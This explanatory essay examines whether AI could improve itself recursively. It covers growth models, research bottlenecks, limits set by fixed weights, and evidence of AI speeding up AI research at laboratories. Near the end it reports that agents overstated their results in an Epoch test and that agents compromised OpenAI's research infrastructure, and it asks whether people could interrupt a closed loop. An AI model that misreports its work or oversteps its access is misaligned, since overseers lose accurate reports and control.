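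Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced most of that difference within a few million years. If each gain in intelligence had required far more selection than the last, the process should have slowed down, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that it had. But further gains may have become harder without slowing the process, because language and social competition may have made intelligence more useful to later humans and so strengthened selection for it.

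He also drew on the history of technology, arguing that people sustained exponential growth for a long time with brains that hardly changed, so a process that also improves the brains should do better. But the number of researchers rose enormously over the same period, so some of the growth came from adding people, not from building on earlier discoveries.

Computer chips give a concrete example of reinvestment. Suppose a team of engineers takes 18 months to double the speed of chips, and the engineers are programs running on the latest chips. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months. The third takes four and a half, and all later doublings fit within 36 months of the start.

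### A simple model of growth

We can generalise this example with a single equation, in which $A$ is the agent's capability:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+d}.$$

The number $d$ measures whether proportional growth gets easier or harder as capability rises. If $d = 0$, the agent grows by the same percentage each year. The time it needs to double its capability from $A$ to $2A$ is

$$\int_A^{2A} \frac{dx}{x^{1+d}} = \frac{1-2^{-d}}{d}\,A^{-d}.$$

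Each doubling of capability takes $2^{-d}$ times as long as the one before, because it starts from twice the capability. For the engineers who run on their own chips, $d = 1$ and the factor is one half. Smaller values of $d$ still make a large difference over ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| $d$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
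|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

With $d = 0.2$, infinitely many doublings fit into $1/(1-0.87)$, or about 7.7 years. With $d = -0.2$, the agent keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

The equation's useful prediction is that growth speeds up until it meets a limit the equation omits, such as the weeks it takes to train a model or the supply of electricity. The equation does not determine how high that limit is. By the fiftieth doubling, the agent would be about a million billion times as capable as at the start, and would double again in under ten hours. It would meet one of these limits long before then, so the infinity is not a realistic forecast.

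The model also assumes that capability is a single number, that the agent immediately applies each gain to its own research, and that $d$ never changes. The last assumption matters most for predicting an explosion. If $d$ is 0.2 for the first five doublings and −0.2 afterwards, progress over roughly the first four years looks exactly like the start of an explosion.

### Harder problems, slow experiments and limited computing power

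The value of $d$ combines two opposing effects. A more capable agent does research faster, but it has already found the easier improvements. If doubling its capability lets it do 41% more research in a month, and the next doubling requires 23% more research than the last, the first effect is larger and $d$ is about 0.2. If the next doubling requires 62% more, the second effect is larger and $d$ is about −0.2.

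There is good evidence that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A defender of the explosion argument can reply that a self-improving AI supplies its own extra researchers faster than any company can hire them. That is a fair reply to the claim that progress must stop, but it leaves open whether the extra research is enough.

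Physical experiments are a different kind of limit, because thinking faster doesn't speed them up. Suppose the engineers spend 15 of their 18 months designing a chip and the other three manufacturing it. After one doubling, design takes 7.5 months, but manufacturing still takes three. The time for a doubling falls to 10.5 months, then 6.75, but never below three. Progress no longer becomes infinitely fast, but it approaches six times its original speed. How much this limit constrains an AI depends on how often its improvements require building something physical, which changes to a scaffold or a training method usually don't.

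Such changes do need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power matter equally. Progress is then proportional to the square root of each:

$$\text{progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}.$$

Suppose that doubling an AI's capability doubles the labour it can supply, and that each doubling needs 52% more progress than the last. With the same number of chips, twice the labour makes progress 41% faster, so each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. If the number of chips also doubles, progress is twice as fast and each doubling takes 24% less time. The AI's improvement could therefore speed up or slow down, depending on how fast its owners can add chips.

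A better researcher may also get by with fewer experiments, for instance by testing ideas on small models first or predicting that an idea won't work. This reduces the limit's effect but doesn't remove it, because some effects appear only in large models.

### Whether a system must understand itself

Apart from the difficulty of the research, sustained improvement may also require an ability that present systems lack. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that this ability is *introspection*, by which they mean that a system can simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself.

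Their starting point is John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann reasoned that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines that are equally complex or more so. His self-copying machine had working parts and a tape that described the whole machine. Zhang and colleagues construct a program with a similar structure:

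1. The program recovers its own full text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
2. It simulates that text for at most $T$ steps.
3. It scores the result.
4. It outputs a revised text, which becomes the next program and repeats the process.

They conjecture that, in their formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They prove only that a self-contained program that can deliberately make any change to itself must include a description of its whole body and something that reads and carries out that description. Neither the conjecture nor the proof guarantees that the changes are improvements.

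Present language models do not meet the requirement. An agent can read its scaffold, but its weights are far too large to fit in its context window, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect or control them. Experiments on whether models have access to facts about themselves that outside observers lack have had mixed results. In one that Zhang and colleagues review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. Another, with 21 models, found no sign of such access in the models' reports about their own judgements.

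Ordinary improvement does not seem to need a complete self-description. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding involved, and the self-editing agents that rely on tests made large gains with little information about their own weights. A chess program can find better values for its pieces just by playing more games. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system below the threshold can improve, but expect its progress to be partial, dependent on outside help or liable to decay. They point out that when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds, though a lack of outside feedback would explain this levelling off equally well.

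The assumption that the program is self-contained also matters. A laboratory keeps its model's weights and training code in files and can run as many copies as it can afford. A model with access to those files would be part of a larger system that has a complete description of itself, even though nobody, including the model, understands what the weights mean. The model could change the weights, run the new version and score it without knowing why the change worked. Understanding the weights would help it choose which changes to try, which might raise $d$ and speed up improvement, but improvement wouldn't require it.

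### Whether fixed weights set a ceiling

If an agent can edit only its scaffold, the unchanged model at its core might limit how far it can improve. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) make this argument for coding agents in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They first show that a capped quality score limits total gains. If the score can never exceed 1 and an agent starts at 0.4, its later gains can add up to at most 0.6, so it can gain 0.01 or more in at most 60 rounds. Over an endless run, the gains have to shrink towards zero.

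The argument about fixed weights adds two assumptions:

- **A scaffold can extend the agent's reach.** For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation. It can then check, and therefore keep, patches that it previously had no way to verify.
- **The weights set an ultimate ceiling.** For a given model, there is some quality that no scaffold the model can build will ever exceed.

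The agent therefore levels off at or below that ceiling, and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise the ceiling. If the agent runs several copies and picks the best answer, it reaches the ceiling of the best copy sooner but goes no higher. A majority vote can do better, but only if the copies fail on different tasks. In one test with 30 workers from a single family of models, more than half of the workers failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

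The second assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a theorem. It is plausible for an agent that edits prompts and small tools. But a processor is fixed too, and people have kept finding new uses for the same processor by writing better software. If the scaffold may run any code, the agent could train a second model and give it the work. The first model's weights would stay frozen but would no longer meaningfully limit the system. The argument also gives no way to calculate the ceiling, which could be just above the agent's present level or far beyond human ability.

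A maximum score can also hide progress. Suppose an agent's failure rate halves with each improvement, so its success rate rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. Its score rises by less each time, but the average number of tasks until its first failure keeps doubling, from 10 to 20 to 40. This means progress has not slowed for someone who wants the agent to work unattended for a week.

In experiments, the gains leveled off when coding agents revised their own work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and most of the improvement came at the start, though the problems left over were also harder. Across 401 working sessions with coding agents, the amount of code changed per commit fell steadily, but it also fell in 9,395 sessions from before programmers used AI. So the cause could be the nature of programming rather than the agents'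 fixed weights.

Nobody has yet run a direct test, which would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time and count how many more tasks the agent could solve. In a related experiment by Xue and Yang, cited by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, a model designed its own improvement process. That process worked better than human-designed ones when the model was strong and worse when it was weaker, which fits the idea that the model limits how much a scaffold can help.

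### How much AI speeds up AI research

The large laboratories avoid this ceiling, if it exists, by training new weights, and they provide the best evidence on whether improvements in AI are speeding up further improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

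Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

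METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But laboratories also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more of this too. In one model that he uses,

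$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing power}^{0.45}.$$

If AI multiplies labour by four, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also buys four times the computing power, progress becomes four times as fast, and less than half of the increase would have happened without the new chips. On this basis, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

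This disagreement is partly about what counts as feedback from AI to AI research. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, the chips count. But that feedback then depends on budgets and chip factories, which AI cannot yet speed up nearly as much as it speeds up writing code.

Whichever share is right, AI must be helping researchers by more than the overall figure suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much more by working backwards from the doubling. Suppose that more training compute and better algorithms each supplied half of past progress. If only the algorithms are now improving faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labour and experiments are equally important and there is no extra computing power, that takes nine times the labour. Cotra settles on a range of four to nine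 times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

Such self-reports may be too high. In a May 2026 survey of AI use by METR (2026), participants typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Counting code can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, which the company says is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity.

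Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's comparison of two periods cannot establish that the compounding will continue, because a tool that doubled the pace of research once and then stopped improving would produce the same result for a while. In the growth model with $d = 0.2$, the pace instead doubles after every five doublings of capability. Distinguishing a single doubling of the pace from repeated doublings takes several more measurements.

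One reason to think the effect is already growing is that the easy ideas are running out faster than before, while Anthropic hires people at much the same rate. AI must therefore contribute more each month just to keep the doubled pace steady, unless extra computing power makes up the difference. METR found nothing that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

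### Faster research and a closed loop

In a closed loop, AI would choose what to work on, run the experiments, judge the results and build the next model, and a better model would do each of these jobs better. People still do some of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a research organisation in which agents put in 3.1 working days for every one that people put in, but people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to release a system. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

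The work that people keep becomes the bottleneck as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with nine weeks of work that AI can do and one week of decisions that people make. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is about five times as fast as before. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project is about nine times as fast, and no AI could make it more than ten times as fast. Each improvement in AI therefore adds less than the last, though this limit disappears in a closed loop.

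The share of the work left to humans can shrink. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. AI can improve itself without human help only when it can do every necessary step, including the hardest, so its average success rate is a poor guide to how close that is.

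Inventing new methods may be one of the hardest steps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent training technique, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper on it to invent something as good. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they already knew of the technique, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test also covered only one technique, whereas a laboratory can try thousands of ideas and needs only a few to work.

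The agents in this test overstated their results in their reports. A person who checks the figures can discard an overstated result. In a closed loop, the next round of research would start from it, unless the loop had its own reliable way to catch the error.

People can also interrupt the process. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Whether people could interrupt a closed loop as easily would depend on whether its designers had kept that decision outside the part that AI runs.
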